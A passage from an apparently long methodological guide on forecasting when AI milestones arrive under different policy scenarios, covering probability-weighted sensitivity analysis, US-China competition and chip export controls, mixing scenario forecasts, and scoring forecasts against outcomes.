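2. Choose a plausible range for each input and write down how likely each value is.
3. Change one input at a time, run the model again and record how far the median moves.
4. Weight each movement by its probability.

A small example with invented probabilities shows why they matter. Suppose a company's compute grows 2.5-fold a year in the central case, and its algorithms improve threefold a year whatever happens to compute. Compute has a 25 percent chance of growing only 1.6-fold a year, about half the central growth rate, and a 25 percent chance of growing fourfold, like Anthropic's spending. There is also a 5 percent chance that Congress will immediately cap capabilities research at 15 percent of compute, which would cut the company's training compute 4.3-fold. With single values for the inputs,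 the model produces one date, which is used in place of the median.

| Change | Chance | Milestone 1 year away | Milestone 5 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 1.6-fold a year | 25% | 3 months later | 17 months later |
| Compute grows fourfold a year | 25% | 2 months earlier | 11 months earlier |
| 15 percent cap | 5% | 9 months later | 9 months later |

Judged only by the size of its effect, the cap matters far more than compute for the nearer milestone. But the cap has only a 5 percent chance of happening, so varying every input between its 10th and 90th percentiles would exclude it and make it seem not to matter at all.

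Weighting by probability avoids both mistakes. Uncertainty about compute moves the nearer milestone by an average of 1.4 months and the later one by 7.1 months, while the cap moves each by 0.4 months. To matter as much as compute, the cap would need a probability of about 16 percent in the case of the nearer milestone and 82 percent in the case of the later one.

The range for compute should also depend on how far away the milestone is. A data centre takes a year or two to build, so companies have already ordered or started building most of what they will use in 2027. If compute growth over the next year could plausibly vary only between 2.2-fold and 2.8-fold, with the same probabilities, this variation would move the nearer date by less than a month in either direction and by 0.4 months on average, the same average as for the cap. A forecaster who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027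 therefore has little reason to rank compute supply above an unlikely but strict law, while one with a median in the 2030s has a strong reason to.

A strict legal cap on compute is comparable to a severe supply shock rather than an ordinary slowdown in chip sales. If a company could get no new chips, the milestone one year away would arrive 10 months late and the one five years away would arrive 50 months late. A law that froze the company's total compute would cause the same delays, because the model represents both scenarios the same way and they differ only in how likely they are.

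The example assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate however much compute researchers have. If algorithmic progress instead depended entirely on experiment compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, slow compute growth would delay the later milestone by 57 months instead of 17, and the cap would delay it by 19 months instead of 9. A modeller unsure which assumption is right should run the comparison under each and publish both results.

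Changing one input at a time also misses interactions between inputs. In the original example, the cap causes a delay of 11 months if compute grows 1.6-fold a year but only 7 months if it grows fourfold, because faster growth makes up the loss sooner. A tariff or a slow permit could therefore lengthen the delay from a research cap by slowing compute growth.

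## Accounting for chip exports and competition with China

The delays in the previous sections apply to American companies. The date of a milestone depends on whichever developer reaches it first, so a US rule can delay it only until a Chinese developer gets there. Modellers therefore also need to estimate when the leading Chinese developer would reach the milestone, which depends partly on how many chips the United States lets China buy.

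### The earlier of two dates

The calculation itself is short:

world date = the earlier of the US date and the Chinese date

Suppose US companies would reach Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) in January 2029 without a US rule, and Chinese developers would reach it 12 months later, in January 2030, with a US rule in force. The table compares a rule that delays US companies by five months with one that delays them by 18 months.

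| US delay | US date | Chinese date | World date | Delay to the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | June 2029 | January 2030 | June 2029 | 5 months |
| 18 months | July 2030 | January 2030 | January 2030 | 12 months |

Under the stricter rule, the last six months of US delay don't change the world date. They only change which country gets there first.

All but one of the published estimates of delay from US rules are under six months, so the correction usually doesn't change them. The exception is Larsen and Dean's estimate of about a year for a 15 percent compute cap, which is long enough for the Chinese date to matter.

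Comparing medians can mislead here too. If a rule delays US companies by 12 months, and China is equally likely to be 6 or 18 months behind the original US date, the world's delay is 6 months in half of the histories and 12 in the rest. The average delay is 9 months, even though the average gap to China is 12. In any history where China would have come first, the US rule delays the world only if it also slows China.

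China might also respond with its own rules. If there is a 20 percent chance that it copies the 18-month rule and delays its developers by the same amount, the expected global delay rises from 12 months to about 13.

### How far behind China is

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the US led China in AI capability by about 4 to 8 months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted frontier AI development. The catch-up time is longer than the lead because much of China's progress comes from the United States. Chinese companies train their own models on the outputs of better American ones (distillation) and use algorithms that Americans discovered, so a US halt would leave them with no new American models or algorithms to copy.

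The two estimates imply how much China depends on US progress. If China is six months behind and would need 12 months to cover that distance alone, it would be moving at half its present pace. If it still needed 12 months but were four months behind, it would be moving at a third of its present pace, and if it were eight months behind, at two thirds.

The same reasoning applies to a rule that slows US companies without stopping them. The next table assumes that China starts six months behind and currently advances as fast as the US. In the last column, half of China's pace rises and falls with the US pace.

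| US pace under the rule | Catch-up time if China keeps its present pace | Catch-up time if half its pace depends on the US |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24 months | 48 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 24 months |
| 0% | 6 months | 12 months |

Dependence doubles the catch-up time in every row. It also limits how far China could pull ahead, because the leading country has nobody to copy. On these numbers, US companies that continued at half speed could lose their lead but would not fall behind.

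That result assumes that China's independent pace stays constant, which favors the United States. Chinese developers will also use their own AI systems for research, and those systems will improve. The AI Futures Project itself concludes more cautiously that domestic rules can gain at most a year or so if China doesn't regulate too.

Theft could let China catch up almost immediately. The project judges that US companies are far from being able to protect their models against a foreign state, so China might obtain superhuman AI right after the US does. If Chinese spies stole the best American model on the day a pause began, the two countries would start with the same model, and the global delay would depend on how much more slowly China advanced than the US would have without the pause. Slower US progress could even give the US a larger lead later, if its companies used the time to improve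 their security.

### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, October 2026), Parrack argues that the US advantage over China should be measured by compute, where it is about nine to one, rather than by the lead in capability. A leading US company has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

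The conversion is close to a square root, so it nearly matches the exponent of 0.5 in Gan's equation, and modelers can use it to check a particular rule. A cap that lowers capabilities research from 64 to 15 percent of compute is a 4.3-fold cut, slightly more than the 3.5-fold advantage. If the Chinese company also started at 64 percent and faced no cap, it would do research about 11 percent faster than the American one. A cap of 18 percent would make their research speeds equal. By this standard, the United States could make most of the cut Larsen and Dean propose without falling behind, but not quite all of it.

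Parrack adds that compute US companies don't use for research still has strategic value, because it can run AI workers in the economy and the military. If China put half of its compute into research and one US company matched that effort, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left over as China, or 15 times as much if three US companies each matched it. Parrack also doubts that a steady pace would be much slower, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

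Parrack considers three objections, one of which is that China might pool its compute while the US could not. Four Chinese developers of equal size would together have 1.14 times the compute of the leading US company, enough to erase that company's advantage. The nine-to-one ratio therefore overstates American safety unless US companies could also combine their efforts.

Another objection is that export controls might fail during the slowdown. If Chinese developers tripled their compute while the leading US company's compute stayed the same, the company's compute advantage would shrink from 3.5-fold to 1.2-fold, and its research would be only 8 percent faster than theirs. A modeller who assumes that the US can keep its lead through a long slowdown is therefore also assuming that export controls will keep working.

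The remaining objection is that the US might lose its lead by accident. The AI Futures Project says that if China surges, US companies can speed up again once Chinese dominance becomes imminent. Officials would have to notice in time and lift the rule quickly, and noticing is harder if a Chinese company keeps its best model secret. A law that Congress could suspend only by passing another law would be poorly suited to a lead of a few months.

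President Trump's condition for accepting guardrails is that they not leave the US far behind China. This reflects the opposite view, that slowing down could lose the US its lead. The best evidence for this view is that nine times as much compute as China has so far given the US a lead of only 4 to 8 months. If the lead is this small because China copies US work, a US slowdown would also remove much of what China copies, and Parrack's argument still holds. If it is small because Chinese researchers get more out of each chip, the compute advantage is worth less than Parrack thinks. The AI Futures Project's catch-up estimate supports the copying explanation, but the estimate is a judgment, and no one has tested it by halting frontier AI development in the US.

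### How much compute China has

A timeline model for China needs an estimate of the compute that Chinese developers can use, wherever it is. This compute comes from four sources: chips bought legally, smuggled chips, chips made in China, and compute rented abroad.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates from 2026. One analyst added up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and Western cloud access, and got the equivalent of about 2.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. A colleague estimated how much compute China's AI workloads require and got 2.8 million. They didn't share their numbers until both had finished, but the second analyst admits to a lot of guesswork and warns that their errors may have cancelled out.

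Estimates of countries' shares of the world total vary more. The Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) gives Epoch AI's October figures, which rely mainly on customs records. In these figures, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of their computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models. The US share of newly acquired computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025.

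| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Parrack's estimate | – | – | 9 to 1 |
| Share held at the end of 2025 | About 75% | Just over 5% | Nearly 15 to 1 |

Ownership figures omit the compute that Chinese companies rent, so the lower ratios are safer inputs for a model of research. Ownership figures are more relevant to estimating how much compute China could still use if the US cut off its access to foreign data centres.

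National totals also don't show how much compute China can concentrate in one place. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own Ascend chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

### What the export rules allow

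The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but several rules changed in 2026.

In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse export licences for certain older chips. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS now decides case by case on chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. The rule limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of the volume sold for use in the United States.

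At the end of May, BIS issued guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences for advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) reports a claim that hundreds of thousands of chips had already reached such subsidiaries.

The largest change took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work between sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers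 above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American companies.

In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) observed that rented compute had become the easiest way around the older controls. A modeller should now reduce the compute that Chinese developers rent abroad, but not to zero, because licences remain possible, small customers fall below the threshold, and enforcement has often come late. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024, and in November 2026 the Treasury secretary said the department had been late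 to restrict exports to it.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Gigawatts measure electricity use, so a modeller needs to know the chips' generation to convert the figure into compute. ChinaTalk's total of 2.7 million already allows for smuggling, so adding these chips to it would count smuggled chips twice. SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese companies to respond to the November rule by training models at home and serving customers from data centres abroad. If they do, the rule would affect their research less than its effect on total rented compute suggests.

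### From chip sales to a Chinese date

The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated in March that the January rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, almost all of them H200s. In computing power, that would be about four times what China could make in the year.

An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so a million H200s would raise China's compute by 37 percent, from ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.7 million H100 equivalents to 3.7 million. A year of domestic production would add a quarter as much, or about 9 percent. The world's stock of compute would more than triple over the same year if it kept growing at recent rates.

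If Chinese research compute stayed 37 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, Gan's exponent of 0.5 implies that research would go about 17 percent faster. A milestone that had been three years away for China would arrive about five months sooner. The gain would be just under three months with an exponent of 0.25 and eight months with 0.8.

In a no-slowdown forecast, those five months might not change the world date, because the US would still arrive first. They matter when the US has a strict rule. In the earlier example, they would move China's date from January 2030 to about August 2029, so a US rule with an 18-month delay would delay the world date by 7 months instead of 12. US rules on AI developers are therefore more effective when chip exports to China are tightly controlled.

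The January rule would allow exports of at most a million chips, so a forecast should use actual deliveries rather than that limit. The rule also requires exporters to show that the sales won't divert factory capacity from American orders. If the sales did divert capacity, they would push the US date back as well as bring the Chinese date forward.

The Institute for Security and Technology found that the policy of allowing chip sales to China didn't appear to be changing the country's effort to build its own chips, although some supporters hope the sales will keep Chinese companies dependent on American designs. A modeller should therefore add imports to domestic production instead of assuming that one replaces the other.

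Anthropic makes export policy the deciding factor in its two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens controls, obstructs distillation and keeps its advantage. In the other, it leaves loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up with the frontier. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the first outcome. But the second scenario illustrates how the US could lose its lead without slowing its own AI development.

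### When China could make enough chips itself

In the longer run, China's date depends on whether it can make advanced chips without foreign machines. The main obstacle is photolithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can make chips down to the 7-nanometre generation, which the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC reached in 2018. Finer chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells commercially and which export controls have kept out of China.

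AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, uses ASML's history to estimate when Chinese machines will be in large-scale commercial use. One method assumes that China will take as long as the global industry did. For EUV, that was 23 years, from the formation of an American research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5-nanometre production in 2020. China would therefore finish in 2038 if it began in 2015, or in 2044 if it began in earnest in 2021. The other method matches China's best current machine to an old ASML model and counts forward from there.

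| Chinese machine in large-scale use | Range from industry history | Range from comparable ASML models |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7-nanometre chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV for 5-nanometre chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

The forecast treats these dates as starting points. China could be faster because it knows which of ASML's approaches worked, has spent heavily, and has recruited former ASML engineers. AI could also speed up the work. But China's suppliers have less experience than ASML's had, and its chipmakers have avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could buy better ones. The ranges are probably too narrow because most of the numbers are based on a single company's history.

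News since June points to slightly earlier dates for DUV. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that China has begun low-volume production of immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. The June forecast compared China's 2025 prototype with ASML's 2007 systems and put a Chinese equivalent of ASML's 2009 model in 2027. If the machines now in production match that model, China is a year ahead of the forecast, and the range based on comparable models moves to 2032–2035. But China's planned output is small compared with ASML's, which is about 130 machines a year, and the June forecast gives more weight to evidence that chipmakers are using Chinese machines on real wafers than to announcements of production. China's EUV prototype has not yet produced a chip.

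For a milestone in the next few years, a modeller can therefore treat China's domestic chip supply as small and its imports as important. For a milestone in the late 2030s, US controls on finished chips may hardly affect when China reaches it. Controls on chipmaking equipment matter between those periods, because China can still import one older type of ASML machine capable of 7-nanometre production. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would try to stop those sales.

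### Export policy is federal policy

Chip exports, like permits and tariffs, depend on federal decisions, so their influence on AI timelines is not evidence that federal policy matters little. A fair comparison would be between federal rules on American developers and federal rules on exports.

Export rules are also much easier to change than statutes. Neither the rule allowing H200 sales nor the November rule needed a vote in Congress. Trump announced the H200 decision on December 8, 2025, and BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put it into effect five weeks later. The November rule took effect the day BIS published it, and according to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

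Three weighted export scenarios would cover most of the range: current controls, looser controls with large H200 sales, and tighter controls. Export rules change more often than Congress passes laws on AI. BIS loosened its rules in January and tightened or clarified them in May and November, so a forecast that holds today's controls fixed until 2030 would almost certainly be wrong. The direction of change is harder to predict because the administration is also protecting a trade truce with China. Trump suggested that Commerce might have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations.

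Congress could still limit the administration's discretion over chip exports. The House has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access to chips, and Senate bills would let Congress review licences for chip exports to China and provide for tracking chips after sale.

### If China agrees to slow down too

Unlike a domestic rule, an international agreement delays both the US and Chinese dates, so China's catch-up time no longer limits the delay. The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement could add years and potentially decades.

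In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described in detail a scenario called Plan A. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the governments do this through a verified deal that bans runaway intelligence explosions, and the world spends about a decade working on alignment and spreading the technology's power widely.

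The project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", so a model can't use its ten years as an estimate of what an agreement would achieve. The project chose a course it would like governments to follow, then worked out what might happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when they have reason to. The plan also needs China to agree and each country to be able to check on the other. The project told Axios that it recommends what would be good even if its audience probably won't listen.

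Even a signed agreement might not last ten years. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter asked what would keep a deal stable if researchers found a way to build superintelligence with very little compute. Both governments could then run such systems in secret. Another noted that the scenario lets compute grow while suppressing algorithmic progress, which would make any algorithmic breakthrough more powerful. A third preferred restricting the chip supply instead and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

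The project also warns that if a deal collapsed, the compute countries had stockpiled could drive a very fast takeoff. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to address this risk. The project considers this mechanism less important for domestic rules, which would not last as long.

To include an agreement, a forecaster has to supply three numbers that Plan A doesn't provide: the chance that both governments sign, how long they comply, and how much of the delay remains if the deal ends. A 5 percent chance of a deal that delays superintelligence by the full ten years would make the average arrival date six months later but hardly change the median. If half of such deals collapsed after two years and the stored compute made up all the lost time, the average would be only three months later.

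## Combining the scenarios into one forecast and checking it

Once each policy scenario has a weight and its own distribution of arrival dates, one formula combines them into an all-in forecast:

chance of arrival by a date = sum over all scenarios of (scenario weight × chance of arrival by that date in the scenario)

The weights must add up to 100 percent. The formula averages probabilities, so *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* calls it "probability averaging." Other names are "mixture" and "linear opinion pool."

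### A worked example

Suppose that without new rules a milestone has a 40 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 20 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029, 10 percent in 2030 and 20 percent after 2030. Suppose also that every day within a given year is equally likely. The median arrival date without new rules is then mid-2028.

The weights below are invented, and each rule delays every date by a fixed amount. The light rule's delay is close to the 126 days that Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day waiting period, and the cap's delay follows Larsen and Dean. The eight-year pause is an assumption.

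| Scenario | Weight | Delay | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No binding rule | 60% | None | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Light rule | 25% | 0.3 years | 28% | 54% | 67% | 77% |
| Compute cap | 10% | 1 year | 0% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| International pause | 5% | 8 years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Combined | 100% | – | 31% | 54% | 65% | 74% |

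For the end of 2028, the formula gives

(0.60 × 60) + (0.25 × 54) + (0.10 × 40) + (0.05 × 0) = 53.5 percent

The combined chance reaches 50 percent at the end of October 2028, so allowing for policy moves the median by four months. The mean moves further:

(0.25 × 0.3) + (0.10 × 1) + (0.05 × 8) = 0.575 years, or about seven months

The pause has a 5 percent chance, but it contributes 0.4 of those 0.575 years, or about 70 percent of the shift in the mean.

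The pause affects the median less than the mean because the median depends only on how many futures reach the milestone before a given date. A future with a pause reaches it after October 2028 whether the pause lasts two years or twenty, but each extra year of pause makes the mean later.

A planner who wants to know when the milestone becomes more likely than not needs the median. Someone estimating the average extra time that policy will provide for safety research needs the mean, but should also report that policy adds a year or less in 95 percent of futures. If there is any chance that the milestone never arrives, the mean date doesn't exist, though the median usually still does.

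### Why averaging the medians gives the wrong date

The four scenarios have medians of mid-2028, October 2028, mid-2029 and mid-2036. The weighted average of these medians is late January 2029, three months later than the correct combined median. The average is too late because it spreads the delay from a pause across every future, although the pause happens in only one future out of twenty.

The error is worse for early dates. If a forecaster averages every percentile this way, the whole no-rule distribution moves seven months later, and the milestone has no chance of arriving before late July 2027. The correct chance by then is 17 percent, mostly from futures with no binding rule. Both methods give the same mean, so checking the mean won't reveal the mistake.

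*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) recommends choosing how to combine predictions according to why they differ. Averaging percentiles suits noisy estimates of the same thing because it cancels some of the noise, while averaging probabilities suits predictions that describe alternative futures because it preserves the differences between them.

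Policy scenarios are alternative futures, since Congress either caps compute or doesn't. But if three forecasters each estimate when the milestone would arrive under the same cap, their answers may be noisy estimates of one distribution. A modeller could average their percentiles within that scenario, then combine the scenarios with the main formula.

### How much each weight matters

The next table changes one assumption at a time. When a rule's weight changes, the weight of "no binding rule" changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

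| Change to the example | Shift in median | Shift in mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 6.9 months |
| Light rule 50% instead of 25% | 4.9 months | 7.8 months |
| Compute cap 20% instead of 10% | 5.2 months | 8.1 months |
| Pause 10% instead of 5% | 5.7 months | 11.7 months |
| Pause 0% instead of 5% | 2.5 months | 2.1 months |
| Pause lasts 16 years instead of 8 | 4.0 months | 11.7 months |

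Doubling the weight of the pause moves the median less than two months further and the mean nearly five months further. Each percentage point of weight on the pause moves the median about ten times as much as a point on the light rule. Doubling the length of the pause has the same effect on the mean as doubling its weight, but doesn't change the median.

Nobody has good enough evidence to distinguish a 5 percent chance of an international pause from a 10 percent chance. Even for any binding federal rule, the earlier estimates of the yearly chance ranged from 10 to 33 percent, depending on the formula and on whether an executive order counted. Halving all three rule weights in the example reduces the median shift to two months, and doubling them raises it to eight. An honest summary would therefore be "two to eight months", because a figure such as 122 days would imply more precision than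 the weights support.

Technical disagreement can affect the forecast more than any of these changes. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Putting 35 percent in 2027 and scaling the later years to fit gives a no-rule median of September 2028. Using 65 percent gives October 2027, 11 months earlier. A forecaster with limited time would therefore do better to work on the technical range than to refine the light rule's weight.

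### Letting policy respond to events

The example uses the same weights for fast and slow AI progress, although a government's decision will probably depend on how capable AI has become. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) gives reasons why AI progress could make government restraint more or less likely. Growing risks may persuade governments to restrain AI development. But the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of dangerous models could make restraint difficult or impossible by the time governments want it.

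We can see how much this matters by splitting the no-rule histories into a fast half, in which the milestone arrives before mid-2028, and a slow half, while keeping the pause's overall weight at 5 percent.

| When governments agree to a pause | Shift in median | Shift in mean |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the fast half (10% of those histories) | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Equally often in both halves | 4.0 months | 6.9 months |
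| Only in the slow half (10% of those histories) | 2.7 months | 6.9 months |

A pause in a fast history moves arrival from before the median to after it. In a slow history, arrival was already late, so the pause barely affects the median. The mean shift is the same in every row because the pause always delays arrival by eight years in 5 percent of histories.

The shifts in the forecast also depend on when the rules start. If no rule takes effect until January 2028, the rules don't delay the milestone in the 40 percent of histories where it arrives in 2027. This reduces the shift in the median from four months to two and the shift in the mean from seven months to four. These figures are still too high, because the calculation applies a cap's full one-year delay even to a milestone that was due a few weeks after the cap began.

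Repeal mainly affects the mean. If half of the pauses are repealed after two years and delay the milestone by only that long, the mean shift falls to about five months and the median doesn't change.

Making all these adjustments by hand soon becomes unmanageable. A simulation can draw the policy and technical inputs together:

1. Draw technical inputs such as compute growth and the strength of the feedback from AI research, then simulate a history with no new rules.
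2. Simulate the same history again, month by month. In each month, give the government a chance of adopting a rule, based on how capable AI has become and who holds office.
3. While a rule is in force, change the inputs it affects. If the government repeals it, remove the restriction but keep the effects of the lost time.
4. Record the earlier of the US and Chinese arrival dates in both versions, and repeat many times.

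The all-in forecast for a given date is the share of second versions in which the milestone has arrived by then. Subtracting the first version's arrival date from the second's in each pair gives a distribution of delays.

The AI Futures Project has some of the tools for this. Lifland links to a policy explorer that shows example trajectories under a waiting period. But the user chooses the rule, so using the results in a forecast still requires an estimate of the probability that the rule will be adopted.

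*GPS-Bench* (2026) simulates the political side with AI agents that play companies, citizens and governments, and it feeds each policy decision back into the simulated world. In a run covering 2022 to 2025, the simulation reproduced 15 of 17 real decisions. That sample is too small to show that the feedback improved accuracy, and *GPS-Bench* claims only that the feedback did no harm.

### Restraint already in the baseline

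A forecaster who starts from a median that already allows for regulation will count the same slowdown twice. In the example, applying the weights a second time, to the combined distribution, would move the median from the end of October 2028 to March 2029, making the total shift eight months instead of four.

Double-counting is harder to notice when the trend already includes the effect of a restraint, as it does for existing chip controls and permit delays. A scenario in which export controls continue should add no delay, and one in which they tighten should add only the effect of the tightening. The modeller has to add Anthropic's 14-day wait if it began after the data behind the trend ended.

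The modeller can check the forecast by listing every restraint in it with its start date. Any restraint that began before the data ended is at least partly in the baseline. The modeller can then set the weight of "no binding rule" to 100 percent and check that the model returns exactly the no-slowdown forecast. If it doesn't, another input contains a hidden policy assumption.

### What the grading of AI 2027 could score

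The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared measurable quantities with the scenario's predictions to estimate how fast progress was relative to the scenario. A score of 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. They then used the score to adjust their forecasts.

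| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

In February 2026 the overall score was about 65 percent. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of during 2027. By July, more data had raised the preliminary score to 75 percent.

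The score depends heavily on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories such as compute and revenue, then across categories. Giving each of the 15 predictions equal weight would have produced a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, partly because seven of them were about compute, which was mostly on pace. At 84 percent, the takeoff would end in about July 2028, nearly a year earlier than at 65 percent. Anyone grading a forecast should therefore choose the averaging method before the results come in.

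An unclear prediction can also receive two different scores. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the project's April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the project had published, which contained an error.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also adjusted for slower growth in training compute and human labour, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If permits or tariffs cause part of that slower growth, a forecaster who starts from the adjusted dates and adds a separate delay for them would count their effect twice.

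The grading also shows that a score can quickly go out of date. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic implied in November that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Nine months earlier, real progress had been well behind the scenario overall.

Some claims got only a qualitative grade. The scenario put the leading US company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* judged the real lead to be zero to two months. A comment on the paper's LessWrong copy points out that claims about whether a model is aligned are even harder to grade, because nobody can measure alignment the way they measure a benchmark score.

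None of the measures that Lifland and Kokotajlo discuss is a federal rule. A pace score works for revenue, which can grow at 65 percent of the predicted rate, but it would not suit a federal rule, because Congress either has or hasn't passed a law by the deadline.

### Scoring forecasts about policy

Epidemiologists have had to score forecasts that depended on policy. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022, each with four scenarios that differed in factors such as vaccination and new variants. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) first graded the scenarios' assumptions, then scored the projections only for weeks in which a scenario had stayed close to reality, which left 31 percent of the total. Otherwise, a good model would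 have scored badly whenever its scenario didn't happen.

Unexpected variants invalidated the scenarios in half of the rounds, after 22 weeks on average. AI policy can change just as abruptly, as it did with the June 2026 export directive, so forecasters should expect to replace their scenarios often.

The hub's results also support wide intervals. A typical single model's 95 percent intervals contained only about 40 percent of the outcomes, compared with about 80 percent for the combined forecast. If AI forecasters are equally overconfident, a modeller should keep the differences between their forecasts even within one scenario.

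The same approach, applied to AI policy, would score three things separately.

Forecasters can check the scenario weights first, using a Brier score that adds up the squared errors of all the weights. The example's weights would score 0.24 if no binding rule existed on the chosen date and 1.24 if a compute cap was in force. Giving every scenario 25 percent would score 0.75 in either case. One result is weak evidence of the quality of the weights, so forecasters should publish new ones every year and average the scores.

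The next step is to score the arrival dates, but only for the scenario that occurred. The dates for the other scenarios should stay on record unscored.

Forecasters can't score the delay estimate directly, because nobody will see what would have happened without the rule. They can instead predict things that a rule should change soon after it takes effect. For a compute cap, these might include the share of compute that audited companies devote to capabilities research and the growth of the Epoch Capabilities Index over the next six months. A badly wrong prediction would count against the model, though a correct one wouldn't prove the delay estimate.

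Past decisions can provide a faster test of policy forecasts. On 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025, the model in *GPS-Bench* recovered 77 percent of the outcomes, with a Brier score of 0.11. Its accuracy was 95 percent on clear cases but 66 percent on hard ones. Because the outcomes may have been in the model's training data, the researchers described the decisions neutrally and added eight synthetic cases, all of which the model got right. A Brier score also needs a simple baseline for comparison. If 80 percent of a set of bills failed, someone who gave every bill a 20 percent chance of passing would score 0.16 without knowing anything about any individual bill.

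Forecasts of public opinion should be scored too, because opinion affects what Congress does. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the predictions of 421 people with the outcomes. Their median forecast was close on most benchmarks, but they expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 percent did. A forecaster who had relied on that expected rise in concern would probably have given too much weight to scenarios that depended on it. However, *GPS-Bench* cites polling in which concern about AI rose from 57 to 72 percent between 2022 and 2025.

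Accuracy on short-term forecasts doesn't establish whose long-term forecasts are right. In the same survey, the short-term forecasts of people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those of people who expected it later.

Few forecasters keep any public record. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. These are yes-or-no predictions, so the record shows how often the authors were right but not whether their confidence was justified. Sarma and colleagues want institutions independent of the AI companies to test influential timeline models and compare the models' predictions with outcomes.

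### What a published forecast should state

A reader should be able to replace the author's political judgments without rebuilding the model. For that, the forecast has to state:

- whether it assumes no slowdown or includes the chance of one, with the exact wording of any condition;
- each policy scenario, its weight and the date to which the weight applies;
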